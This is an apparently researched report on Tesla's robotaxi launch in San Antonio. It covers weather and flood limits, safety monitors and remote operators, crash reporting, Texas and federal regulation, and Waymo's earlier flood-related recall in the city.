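According to Tesla's plan for first responders, dated 27 April 2026, the robotaxis may drive on all public roads, day and night, in light and moderate rain, fog and snow. Tesla wrote the plan for Texas half a year before the San Antonio launch, and the limits may have changed since.

The plan's chapter on operating limits does not mention low sun. In San Antonio in early November, the sun sets at about a quarter to six, so drivers heading west in the evening rush hour have it in their eyes. Direct sun can wash out the part of a camera's picture that shows a traffic light or a pedestrian. Teslarati reported that before the Austin launch in 2025, NHTSA asked how Tesla would assess its system's reaction to reduced visibility.

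Tesla's operating hours give some indirect evidence about glare. According to Teslarati, its unsupervised cars in Austin stopped running in mid-afternoon until early May 2026, when the company extended their hours into the evening. Cars in Dallas and Houston had run in the evening since April. The robotaxis have therefore driven through many Texas sunsets, but nobody outside Tesla knows how often glare caused trouble. Tesla may also be more cautious in practice than its plan requires, since the plan already allowed driving at any hour when the Austin cars were still stopping in mid-afternoon.

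Tesla is clearer about heavy rain, which it groups with flooding, ice and hurricane-strength winds as extreme weather that the cars are not intended for. When Tesla expects such weather, the cars accept no new rides. A car caught in it should pull over and park at the nearest safe place, and support staff can then recover the car and its passengers. The chapter gives no rainfall rate at which moderate rain becomes heavy, so riders cannot tell in advance when the service will stop.

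Flooding is a particular danger in San Antonio, where many roads dip through creek beds at low-water crossings. A storm upstream can flood a crossing even when no rain is falling there, so a rule based on local rain may take effect too late. Tesla's plan has two other safeguards, but both depend on someone knowing about the flooding before the car arrives. The cars can follow public safety alerts, either by avoiding the affected roads or by returning to a charger or car park. Officials can also phone Tesla to close off the area within 1,000 feet of a given point, for about an hour unless they ask for longer.

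If nobody does, the car has to recognise the flood from its cameras. A camera can show the surface of muddy water but not its depth. Lidar has much the same difficulty, and one of Waymo's cars ended up in floodwater despite its extra sensors. Nedelea reports that version 15 of FSD should avoid deep standing water, but Tesla made that promise for owners' cars, where a driver can still brake.

A video from Miami in July 2026 shows a robotaxi driving through flooded streets. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Navigates Flooded Streets Autonomously in Miami*, from a seller's blog, presents this as an achievement. It could just as well be a cause for concern, because Tesla's plan for Texas rules out driving in floods. According to the blog, the clip does not make clear whether the car slowed down.

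The chapter on operating limits also omits rail crossings, although permission to use all public roads would include them. Pierce found that the app often refuses bookings at railway crossings, but this restricts where riders can get in and out, and the cars may still drive across. To cross safely, a car has to recognise the lights and barriers and wait until there is room for it on the far side. An end-to-end network has to learn to wait for room from its training data, unless Tesla adds a separate rule. The instruction to pull over after a fault also has to account for crossings, since a car must not stop on the tracks.

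Tesla says the cars can follow a path marked by cones at roadworks and respond to clearly visible hand signals from first responders. This description does not include the road workers who direct traffic at many building sites. In his June talk, Elluswamy showed the model detecting from the scene that a road was blocked and that it needed another route. Road authorities can also keep robotaxis away from a site by calling Tesla's telephone line, but each closure covers only about a ninth of a square mile.

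## Who supervises the cars

### Reports from San Antonio

When Tesla opened the service in San Antonio, it did not say whether safety monitors would ride in the cars. 金融界, Schock and the Chinese site DoNews nevertheless called the service unsupervised. DoNews did so in a launch-day brief with a disclaimer that an AI model wrote it. None of the three quotes Tesla on the point, and all may have taken the word from the same announcement.

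An article on the Chinese finance site 新浪财经, also AI-generated, left San Antonio off its 5 December list of cities where Tesla carries passengers without a monitor. It doesn't include San Antonio among the cities where Tesla plans to launch either, so the omission probably means that the model that wrote the article missed the launch, not that the cars there have monitors.

Tesla's practice in the other Texas cities is still the best reason to think that the front seats in San Antonio are empty. Particle.news' *Tesla Starts Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston With Tight Geofences* reports that when Tesla opened in those cities in April 2026, it posted videos of Model Ys with nobody in the front seats but did not disclose whether the rides were supervised. Its silence about San Antonio is therefore not a sign that it put monitors in the cars there.

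Any rider in San Antonio could see who else was in the car, but no rider or reporter seems to have published an account. Such an account still wouldn't show whether Tesla's staff were watching from an office or from a second car driving behind.

### Safety monitors and chase cars

Monitors sat in the passenger seat in Austin and in the driver's seat in San Francisco, according to Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge. The San Francisco monitors therefore had a steering wheel and pedals and could drive the car. The Austin monitors had no pedals, but Wccftech reported that they could give two commands on the car's screen, "emergency stop" and "pull over".

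Those commands are useful if the car is about to hit something in front of it, but less so if it has stopped halfway across a junction with a lorry approaching from the side, because the monitor would then need to accelerate. A monitor in the passenger seat might reach over and grab the wheel, but it is hard to steer well from there.

Tesla did not explain the monitors' job in any detail. Smart Cities Dive asked the company in June 2025 whether a monitor could step in to prevent a crash, and got no reply. After the first day of rides, Fortune (2025) wrote that it was unclear how much influence the monitors had over the car, and whether someone was sometimes driving it remotely. Tesla answered the question about remote driving nine months later, in a letter to a US senator.

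Electrek described the early service as Tesla's consumer software with the supervising driver moved to the passenger seat. DSHR's Blog (2026) went further, arguing that FSD needs a human behind the wheel and that Tesla endangered bystanders by putting the human in the passenger seat or in another car. The point about the seat is sound, since an employee without pedals is a weaker safeguard than one with them. According to GDN Online, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise also started their services with safety drivers, in 2018 and 2020. Those drivers sat at the wheel. Tesla would probably answer that its robotaxis were not running the consumer product, and that it designed the software to cope without a driver.

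The second car is usually called a chase car. AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas* mentioned reports in June 2025 that chase cars were following some of the robotaxis. They apparently returned in January 2026, when Tesla began to remove the monitors. EVDANCES's *Tesla Begins Unsupervised Robotaxi Service*, a post on a seller's blog, says videos from those days suggest that a chase car followed the robotaxis that had no one in the front seats.

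Tesla has not said what the people in a chase car do. They can watch how the robotaxi behaves in traffic, protect it from behind if it stalls, and reach it on foot within a minute. They are badly placed to prevent a crash because the robotaxi blocks much of their view of the road ahead. They could intervene only if Tesla has given them a way to send the robotaxi commands.

A chase car requires at least one employee per robotaxi, as a monitor does, plus a second vehicle. A company can afford this while it tests a handful of cars, but not once it runs hundreds. Nobody seems to have reported chase cars in San Antonio.

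### How Tesla removed the monitors

Fortune reported that every robotaxi in Austin had a monitor when the service started in June 2025, and that Musk wanted only about a dozen cars at first to limit the risk. Electrek reported that from September to December he repeatedly promised to remove the monitors by the end of the year.

In December 2025, Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody in them. Around the same time, Musk said at an event held by his AI company xAI that robotaxis without safety drivers would arrive in the city in about three weeks, InsideEVs reported. Tesla first offered such rides to passengers on 22 January 2026, a few weeks later than he had forecast. Tesla planned to increase the share of unmonitored cars over time, TTNews (2026) reported.

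The share of unsupervised cars rose slowly. In mid-March, Electrek found that only one was operating at a time, in a small part of the Austin zone. By mid-April, Particle.news put the number at between four and 12 out of about 80 cars, or 5% to 15%. Axios also reported about a dozen that month and noted that most of the Austin cars still had a safety driver.

Tesla opened Dallas and Houston without monitors while most of its cars in Austin still had them, even though its software was best prepared for Austin. One possible explanation is that Tesla had only two cars in Houston on the opening weekend, so it could have assigned a remote employee to watch each one all day. Doing the same for 80 cars in Austin would have cost more. There is no direct evidence that Tesla did this, but launching without monitors in a new city is less impressive with so few cars.

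Tesla announced the change for all of Austin in June, and 新浪财经 lists the three Florida cities and Fort Worth as also running without monitors. In September, *Tesla inicia servicio de Cybercab en Austin* (2026), a Reuters report carried by La República, still described some of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis as supervised. The Bay Area cars, which have kept a driver behind the wheel, would be enough to make that true.

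Distance figures suggest that the change mostly happened in the summer and autumn. Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a monitor by July. In October Tesla reported a total of 3.1 million miles from 22 January to 18 October, according to 新浪财经's summary of its safety report, so almost nine-tenths of that distance came after the July figure. When Tesla opened in San Antonio three weeks later, it had little more than a summer's experience of running unmonitored cars in large numbers.

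### Remote operators

Most of what the public knows about remote operators comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he asked seven companies about them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At the end of March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the companies' letters and a report of the findings, *Remote Backseat Operators*.

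All these companies employ people who help cars remotely. They step in when a car meets an uncertain or dangerous situation, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, though the exact job differs between companies. For example, a robotaxi in San Antonio might get stuck behind a delivery lorry blocking its lane on a narrow street. If the software waits and still can't identify a safe way past, it sends a request for help to an operator, who views the scene through the car's cameras. A passenger can also start this process, for instance by pressing the Cybercab's stop button.

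The operator may be allowed only to advise the car, or also to drive it. An adviser answers a question or suggests a route, such as passing the lorry on the left, while the software still steers and will brake if a cyclist appears. A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes, so the car's safety depends on what that person sees and how quickly their commands arrive. SAE's standard distinguishes the two as remote assistance and remote driving.

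Waymo told Senator Markey that its remote staff only advise the software and never steer, according to Particle.news' *Senate Probe Reveals Robotaxi Reliance on Remote Staff*. About half of them work in the Philippines. Electrek (2026) had earlier said that Waymo's cars in Texas needed no remote supervision. That is fair if supervision means watching each car all the time, but the cars do rely on remote staff when they get stuck.

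Tesla's operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, California, and may drive the cars remotely. Hawkins's *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene* reports that Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say it allows this. Tesla described remote driving as a last resort for rare cases. Its operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" after trying everything else, according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*.

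According to TechSpot, Tesla set out limits on operators in the letter, dated 26 March 2026. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and the driving software grants access. The operator can then drive at no more than 10 miles per hour.

It is reasonable to allow remote driving. A robotaxi that stalls on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station has to move soon, and a remote operator can drive it slowly to the kerb long before a recovery crew arrives. If Waymo's software cannot act on remote advice, somebody has to travel to the car. Remote driving matters even more for the Cybercab because a police officer cannot drive it out of the way, as they could with a stranded Model Y.

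The argument against remote driving is that the operator is worse placed to drive than a person in the car. The operator sees the street on screens, does not feel the car move, and takes over where the software could not handle the situation.

None of the companies would tell Markey how often their operators step in. This is the most important missing number because it would show whether a car needs help once a month or on every trip. It would also help to know how many cars each operator looks after. If Tesla had one operator for each car, it would need as many people as it did with monitors in the front seat, but they would work from an office.

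### What half a second of delay costs

Video from the car takes time to reach the operator, and a command takes time to travel back. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of half a second, according to an AllMind summary of the companies' answers. Tesla's delay may differ.

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 22 feet in half a second. The operator also needs time to notice the danger and react, and the car needs room to brake. The table assumes a one-second reaction time and firm braking on a dry road, at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

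| Speed | Half-second delay | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22 feet | 44 feet | 43 feet | 109 feet |
| 10 mph | 7 feet | 15 feet | 5 feet | 27 feet |
| 2 mph | 1.5 feet | 3 feet | 0.2 feet | about 5 feet |

If a child ran into the road 60 feet ahead of a car going 30 miles per hour, a remote operator could not stop the car in time. Neither could a monitor in the front seat, who has no transmission delay but would still need 87 feet. Software that reacted in a fifth of a second would stop the car in about 52 feet, so only the software could prevent the crash.

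People can prevent crashes that develop more slowly. A monitor might notice that the car is heading for a closed lane and press the stop button with several seconds to spare. A remote operator could do the same if they happened to be watching that car and Tesla lets them send a stop command at speed. The 2-mile-per-hour limit applies to taking over the driving, and other rules may cover stop commands.

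The last two rows suggest why Tesla set its limits so low. At 10 miles per hour, a remotely driven car needs 27 feet to stop, nearly twice the length of a Model Y. An open street has enough room for that, but an operator manoeuvring between a kerb and a row of barriers would have to stay well below Tesla's limits.

The distance between the operator and the car adds very little delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 125 miles per millisecond, so it could reach San Antonio from Palo Alto in around 12 milliseconds and from the Philippines in around 70. Most of a half-second delay would come from processing the video and sending it over the mobile network. Waymo's advisers can work from another continent mainly because the car still drives itself and can wait for an answer.

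### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Companies must report certain robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Each report includes a short narrative of what happened. Electrek reported that Tesla was still blacking out all of its narratives in March 2026 as confidential business information. Tesla has since made at least some of them public.

In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Motorhead used the narratives to identify five in which a remote operator was driving, and considers Tesla at fault in all five. The count of five is one critic's reading, but anyone can check it against the public reports.

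In four of the five cases, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself, and the operator took control to get it moving again and then crashed it. The fifth narrative gives no reason for the takeover. The other four fit Tesla's account of remote driving as a way to free stuck cars. If the operators kept to the limits in the letter, they were going no faster than 10 miles per hour.

Two of the crashes happened before 22 January 2026. Until then, every Tesla robotaxi that carried passengers had a monitor. Unless these crashes occurred during the tests with empty cars, an employee with a stop button was in the car each time and did not prevent the remote driver's mistake from causing a crash. The monitor may have had no time to react, or may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the obstacle.

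According to Motorhead, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver field in two of the five reports and mentioned one only in the narrative. While the narratives were blacked out, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have known that a remote operator was involved in those two crashes. Anyone who counts such crashes from the form's fields alone will still miss them.

Tesla also reported that its driving system was "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a human was driving. NHTSA's rule covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so Tesla may have meant that the software was active shortly before impact. The entry still makes the data harder to use, since a reader would normally blame the software for a crash that a person caused.

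Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, which supports the companies' account of how they work. Their remote staff could still have contributed to crashes, because an adviser who wrongly tells a car that a lane is open can cause one even though the software is steering.

### Does remote driving rule out Level 4?

The five crashes have become part of the dispute over whether Tesla's robotaxis count as Level 4. Critics argue that a car that needs a person to drive it out of trouble does not. DSHR's Blog makes a similar argument, citing Tesla's own statements that it still needs drivers and remote operators.

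Level 4 does not require a car to finish every trip. If the software detects that the car is stuck and stops it safely without human help, it has done what the standard requires. A person who then moves the car, remotely or from the driver's seat, begins a separate period of driving. Motorhead accepts this and writes that the crashes do not disqualify Tesla from Level 4.

The reply works only if the cars stopped somewhere safe. A robotaxi has completed its task if it halts at the kerb, but not if it freezes in the middle of a junction. Motorhead's summary that the cars "had stopped or couldn't proceed" fits either situation, and the unexplained fifth case could be worse for Tesla than the others. Where the cars stopped would therefore be better evidence on this point than the fact that a human later drove them.

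A system that depends on a human in an emergency is not at Level 4. Wccftech was therefore wrong to suggest, when the service began, that Tesla would get around a Texas requirement for Level 4 by having remote operators take over in an emergency. Under the limits in Tesla's letter, an operator can take the controls only at walking pace or below. The operator cannot rescue a car at 30 miles per hour, so in an unmonitored car the software has to handle emergencies alone.

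That counts in favour of Tesla's Level 4 label, but it offers passengers little reassurance. SAE's levels describe what the maker designed a system to do, not how well it performs. A company could remove every human safeguard from mediocre software and still truthfully call the design Level 4.

The crash reports cannot show how risky remote driving is either, because they leave out the takeovers that went well. Three of the five crashes happened after 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead. If Tesla's operators took over 300 times in that period, they crashed once in every 100 takeovers, which would be alarming, but if they took over 30,000 times, they crashed once in every 10,000. Tesla knows which figure is closer, but it declined to tell Markey.

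## What Texas and federal rules require

Texas authorizes robotaxi companies statewide, and Tesla has had its authorization since May 2026. It did not need a new state permit or the city's permission to carry passengers in San Antonio. Federal rules set standards for the cars and require companies to report crashes.

### The Texas authorization

Texas passed its first law on driverless cars in 2017, and for years the state required no special permit for a driverless taxi service. Tesla started in Austin under those rules in June 2025, just after lawmakers agreed on stricter ones in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*. The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 1 and the House by 96 to 42. To take effect immediately, the bill needed the votes of two-thirds of all members in both chambers. It fell four short of the 100 it needed in the House, so it took effect on 1 September 2025.

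Companies had until 28 May 2026 to comply. The law gave them 90 days from the date the state's detailed rules took effect, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) set that date as 27 February 2026. Fort Worth and San Antonio are the only Texas cities where Tesla has launched its robotaxi service since the deadline.

The law applies to cars capable of Level 4 or Level 5 driving. A company needs authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially in such a car without a human driver. Doing so without authorization is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. Private owners don't need authorization for personal use, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. An owner's Model Y that joined Tesla's fleet would be in commercial use, so it would need to operate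 under an authorization.

To get authorization from Texas, a company must state in writing that each car can obey traffic law, has a recording device and complies with federal safety standards. Each car also needs registration and insurance. If the driving system fails, the car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the law defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. A stop in the middle of an intersection may not meet that definition.

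The state does not test the cars. The department must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and does not expire, but the company must report changes within 30 days, including each car it adds.

The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how police, fire and ambulance crews can reach its support staff, move or tow a car, and recognize when the car is driving itself. According to Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), an officer who wants to stop a robotaxi should follow it with lights and siren on. The car should then pull over, lower its front windows and connect the officer to support staff. Tesla advises officers to put chocks under the wheels, because the car is so quiet that it can seem to be off when it isn't.

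Tesla Robotaxi LLC, a Tesla subsidiary, appeared in the state's online system as an authorized operator on 28 May 2026, the day of the deadline, according to the trade site EVMagz. It already had a state ride-hailing licence, the kind that Uber and Lyft hold, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025) reported. Anyone can look up a company's status online, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The entry shows that Tesla made the required statements, but not that anyone checked them.

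It is unclear from the public record whether Tesla's plan covers the Cybercab. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a plan for "Tesla Robotaxi" but none for the Cybercab by name, and the April version of Tesla's plan describes only the Model Y. Tesla may have filed a newer version under the same entry. The uncertainty didn't affect San Antonio at first, because the service there began with the Model Y.

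### How the state can stop a service

The department can act faster for missing paperwork than for dangerous driving. If a company fails to update its documents, or to send one within five days of a request, the department may suspend its authorization immediately. The department told the City of Dallas that it could also request documents when it suspected a safety problem. But the company can end such a suspension by sending the document.

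The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend an authorization over dangerous driving only after determining that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) defines such injury as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss of a bodily function. Blocking a street for an hour does not usually meet that standard.

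The department must then notify the company and give it a reasonable period to correct the fault. If the company doesn't, the department issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has another ten to complete it. The suspension begins only after that, so a company could keep operating for up to 20 days after the decision, in addition to the time it had to correct the fault. The company can then request a hearing. If the hearing isn't held within 60 days of the final determination, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

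The department also interprets the law as giving it power over individual cars, not a whole fleet. This works well for a fault in one car, such as a worn brake. But a software fault affects every car that runs the same version, so the department might have to make its case for hundreds of cars at once.

### Safety monitors and the law

The law distinguishes cars with a human driver from cars without one, and defines a human driver as a person in the car "who controls all or part of the dynamic driving task". That task includes steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the road. The law does not mention safety monitors, but a supervisor at the wheel, as in Tesla's Bay Area cars, would almost certainly count as a human driver. A company could therefore run that kind of service in Texas without the authorization that an empty car needs.

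A monitor in the passenger seat is harder to classify because they watch the road and can stop the car but may not control any part of the driving. Tesla can avoid the question because it has the authorization, and the law doesn't bar employees from riding in an authorized car. It could add or remove monitors in San Antonio overnight without telling the state.

Remote operators do not count as human drivers under Texas rules. When the City of Austin asked about this, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles replied that the definition covers only people in the car. A car supervised from an office is therefore legally driverless. But if the software needed constant supervision, it would be SAE Level 2, and the rule that lets a car drive without a licensed human would not apply. Texas relies on the company's word that its software does not need constant supervision. The department declined Austin's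 request to make companies disclose their SAE level, saying it had no authority to do so.

### What Tesla has to disclose

The law does not require Tesla to tell riders or the city whether a monitor will be in the car. The application requires only company details, the basic facts about each car that appear on the state's list, and the required statements. Austin wanted the rules to specify what companies must report to cities, including local fleet sizes, routes and crashes. It also wanted notice when a company removed the driver's controls. The department replied that the law gave it no power to require any of this.

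Tesla's plan for first responders comes closest to a public answer on whether a monitor is on board. It describes the driver's seat as empty whenever the car is driving itself. A monitor could still be on board, since Tesla's monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat.

Police may be able to find out more after a crash, but Tesla's plan requires them to present legal documents, such as a search warrant or subpoena, to get camera recordings and other data from the car.

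### Who gets the ticket

While the driving system is on, the software is legally the operator of the car, but police must issue any ticket to the company that holds the authorization, here Tesla Robotaxi LLC. If a car has no authorization, the ticket goes to its owner. The department's information sheet for police instead defines the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. The law takes precedence over the sheet, though Tesla would be responsible under either definition.

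The company also gets the ticket when its remote staff give the car bad advice. In January 2026, one of Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus in Austin after a remote employee wrongly told it it could, according to a preliminary federal report described by The Texas Tribune (2026). The software was still driving, so under the 2025 law a ticket for the same mistake would go to Waymo, not the employee.

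A person who takes over the driving is responsible for it. In March 2026, San Antonio police ticketed the person behind the wheel of a Waymo that had crossed barriers at a house fire and driven on the left side of the road. *Driverless Vehicle Enters Incident Scene in San Antonio* (Nicol, 2026) reports that Waymo blamed human error rather than the automated system.

The law is less clear when a remote operator is driving the car. If the driving system is off, the rule that makes the software the operator no longer applies, and ordinary traffic law would probably treat the remote operator as the driver. But Tesla reported its system as engaged in all five crashes that Motorhead attributed to remote driving. A police officer could have trouble deciding whom to ticket.

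### Why San Antonio cannot license or ban the service

Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. The 2025 law kept the ban, and a city may not impose "a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of an automated vehicle. Cities have often required taxi companies to hold a franchise, which is a city's permission for a business to use its streets. San Antonio therefore cannot limit the number of robotaxis, charge them for a local permit or require monitors in them.

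Fortune (2025) reported that before Tesla's first launch, a city spokesman said Austin could not require the company to share its plans in advance. San Antonio cannot require this either, so Tesla was free to announce its service there on the day it began.

The city still has some influence. Its police enforce traffic law, and like anyone else, it can report serious safety problems to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The city also controls land use, which affects where Tesla can charge and park its cars. On 21 July 2026, the city's Zoning Commission voted 8 to 2 for a Tesla charging lot on West Josephine Street, near a public elementary school, according to the San Antonio Report. City staff had recommended denial because a parking lot did not fit plans for a dense, walkable area.

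Commissioner Moses Leib Duewel argued that robotaxis would reduce the number of miles driven in the city. This is doubtful, because robotaxis also drive empty between rides. Commissioner Melissa Loseff made a stronger argument against the lot, that it did not fit the area. The landowner's attorney said that Tesla could program its cars to avoid the street in front of the school. This would be voluntary, because the city has no power to regulate how the cars drive.

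The commission only makes recommendations, so the case went to the City Council. The council's August agenda describes a 0.78-acre site for taxi parking and dispatch, with no washing or repairs allowed. At about 325 square feet per car, including lanes, the lot could hold roughly 100 cars. It is unclear how the council voted, and Tesla could have started the service from other sites.

### What the city has said and arranged

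San Antonio's preparations mostly concerned Waymo, which arrived before Tesla. City spokesperson Brian Chasnoff told The Texas Tribune in March 2026 that police and firefighters had received training and a quick-reference guide on handling an unresponsive car, contacting the company and redirecting cars away from an incident. Waymo had met with both departments in late 2025.

That training should help with any robotaxi, but it would not cover what is specific to Tesla's cars. Austin's crews later trained on the Cybercab itself, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026). The report dates from 30 September, almost four weeks after the Cybercab entered service there. Tesla does not seem to have announced similar training in San Antonio.

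The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) advises residents to cross at marked crosswalks, give the cars space and not touch them. The March guide mentions only Waymo. Much of its advice applies equally to Tesla, but its description of cars with lidar and radar does not.

Texas's ride-hailing law lets airports set their own rules and fees for pickups, so the city probably has more say over robotaxis at the airport than on its streets. Waymo reported that airport director Jesus Saenz welcomed its service in October. The airport has not publicly announced a similar arrangement with Tesla.

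San Antonio also keeps no public record of incidents involving self-driving cars, although the state has a crash database that includes them, according to Axios. Austin had logged 230 incidents by March 2026, including blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. Most such problems never appear in crash data because they don't involve a collision. San Antonio could start a similar log without regulating anyone, which would give it better evidence if it wanted the state to act.

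### Federal standards and the Cybercab

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards and do not need NHTSA's approval before selling them. The agency can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals, so Tesla can run it as a robotaxi without changing the equipment that the standards require.

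The Cybercab has more difficulty meeting federal standards because several were written for cars with a human driver. The braking standard, for example, has traditionally required a foot control. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels, but that did not resolve the problems with the other standards. A manufacturer whose car does not comply can apply for a temporary exemption, normally for up to 2,500 cars a year. That limit would cover all the Cybercabs on the Texas list at the end of November, but it is far below Musk's figure of two million.

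Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* mentions a certification label on the door pillar but does not give its wording. Federal rules require such a label on every new car, and if the car has an exemption, the label must list the standards from which it is exempt. A rider could check a Cybercab's label for an exemption. NHTSA was still evaluating the situation when the car entered service and did not say whether it considered the car compliant.

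The Texas authorization also requires Tesla to state that its cars meet the federal standards. Since 2021, Texas has exempted cars designed to be driven only by software from state equipment rules meant for human drivers, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Current Texas laws*. The 2025 law also exempts robotaxis from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors, which helps a two-seater like the Cybercab.

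### The order to report crashes

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly, but only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

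For Level 2 systems, the order requires companies to report only serious crashes. Because Tesla classes its robotaxis as Level 4, it must also report minor crashes that it would not have to report for its customers' cars.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla used this option to black out its narratives. The city and month of a crash stay public, so a reported crash in San Antonio would still be visible. The form also has a field for the type of driver or operator the car had. If Tesla fills it in correctly, a crash report could become the first official evidence of whether the company uses monitors in San Antonio.

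The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so you can't tell from the reports alone whether ten crashes reflect a high crash rate or a lot of driving.

### Arguments over the light Texas regime

Texas is trying to attract robotaxi companies. A welcome packet from the Texas Department of Transportation advertises the state's business-friendly economy, its "understandable regulatory framework" and more than 314,600 miles of public roads. The short application form also went to the Office of the Texas Governor for review as a possible barrier to competition.

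A good argument for this approach is that cars often cross city boundaries. Collin Moffett, a transport planner in North Texas, told The Texas Tribune that different rules in every city could seriously hinder the industry. San Antonio surrounds several small cities, such as Alamo Heights, so under local rules a robotaxi might need two permits for a ten-minute trip. This argument supports uniform statewide rules, but those rules could still be strict.

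Supporters also expect driverless cars to save lives, in which case delaying them would mean more deaths. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told The Texas Tribune that driverless cars already had a much lower fatality rate than human drivers. Most of the evidence for this comes from Waymo, which has a much longer record than Tesla. Texas applies the same rules to every company, including those whose cars have driven too few miles to show how safe they are.

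Critics object that nobody checks the cars before or after they start carrying passengers. First responders and University of Texas researchers want the state to require continuing safety checks, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026). Austin fire captain Matt McElearney said crews had repeatedly reported cars that failed to recognize hand signals or the stop arms on school buses.

Fines may not be enough to stop robotaxis from breaking traffic laws. Austin's school district gave Waymo 25 tickets for illegally passing school buses between August 2025 and March 2026. Waymo paid each one on time, and its cars kept passing buses. Assistant school police chief Travis Pickford said human drivers, by contrast, tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet drives far more than one person does, but a fine meant for an individual driver is a weak incentive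 for a large company. Federal investigators put more pressure on Waymo, which issued a recall.

In April 2026, local television showed a Waymo driving the wrong way through the pickup lane of an elementary school in Alamo Heights, days before floodwater swept away another Waymo, according to the San Antonio Current's *Waymo pauses San Antonio service after a car is swept away*. The department might have been able to act on the flood incident, because it could have killed a passenger. The school incident would have been harder to bring under the serious-injury standard, although most parents would want it investigated.

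Texas could keep its single statewide permit and still require companies to tell cities how many cars they run, whether anyone supervises them from inside, and where they have had problems. Reporting this information would not delay a launch, though Tesla might object that competitors would learn from it. The department has said it lacks the power to demand most of it, so the legislature would have to change the law. The next regular session begins in January 2027.

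## Competition with Waymo and with human drivers

Waymo opened in San Antonio eight and a half months before Tesla, but it carried no passengers there for about five of those months, after floodwater swept away one of its cars. When Tesla arrived in November 2026, Waymo had been open to everyone in the city for less than four weeks.

### Waymo's first year in San Antonio

Waymo began testing on the city's roads in May 2025 and started offering rides to its employees that November, according to CultureMap San Antonio. It invited its first public riders on 24 February 2026, the same day it did so in Dallas, Houston and Orlando, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).

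Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli told Axios that the first fleet had "dozens" of Jaguar I-Paces and would grow to "hundreds". The cars served about 60 square miles, from North Star Mall, near the inner ring road, to downtown and the fairgrounds. The local television station KSAT (2026) reported that they stayed off highways. Waymo added the airport in April, a few days before the flood, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

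On 20 April, during heavy rain, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. No one was injured. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the car had detected the flooding but slowed down instead of stopping.

ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents that describe a general flaw in the software. On faster roads, it might slow the car for water the car could not cross, without stopping. Slowing down does not protect a car from deep water, and about two feet of moving water can carry away most SUVs. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, since the car behind may not stop in time.

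Waymo suspended its service in the city. In May it recalled its whole fleet of 3,791 cars for an over-the-air software fix, according to Electrek (2026). Until the fix was ready, Waymo limited the cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, TTNews reported. It also updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

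CultureMap San Antonio later wrote that Waymo had taken all 3,791 cars off the road. It almost certainly misread the recall, because the cars did not need to go to a workshop. In mid-June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) still reported that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

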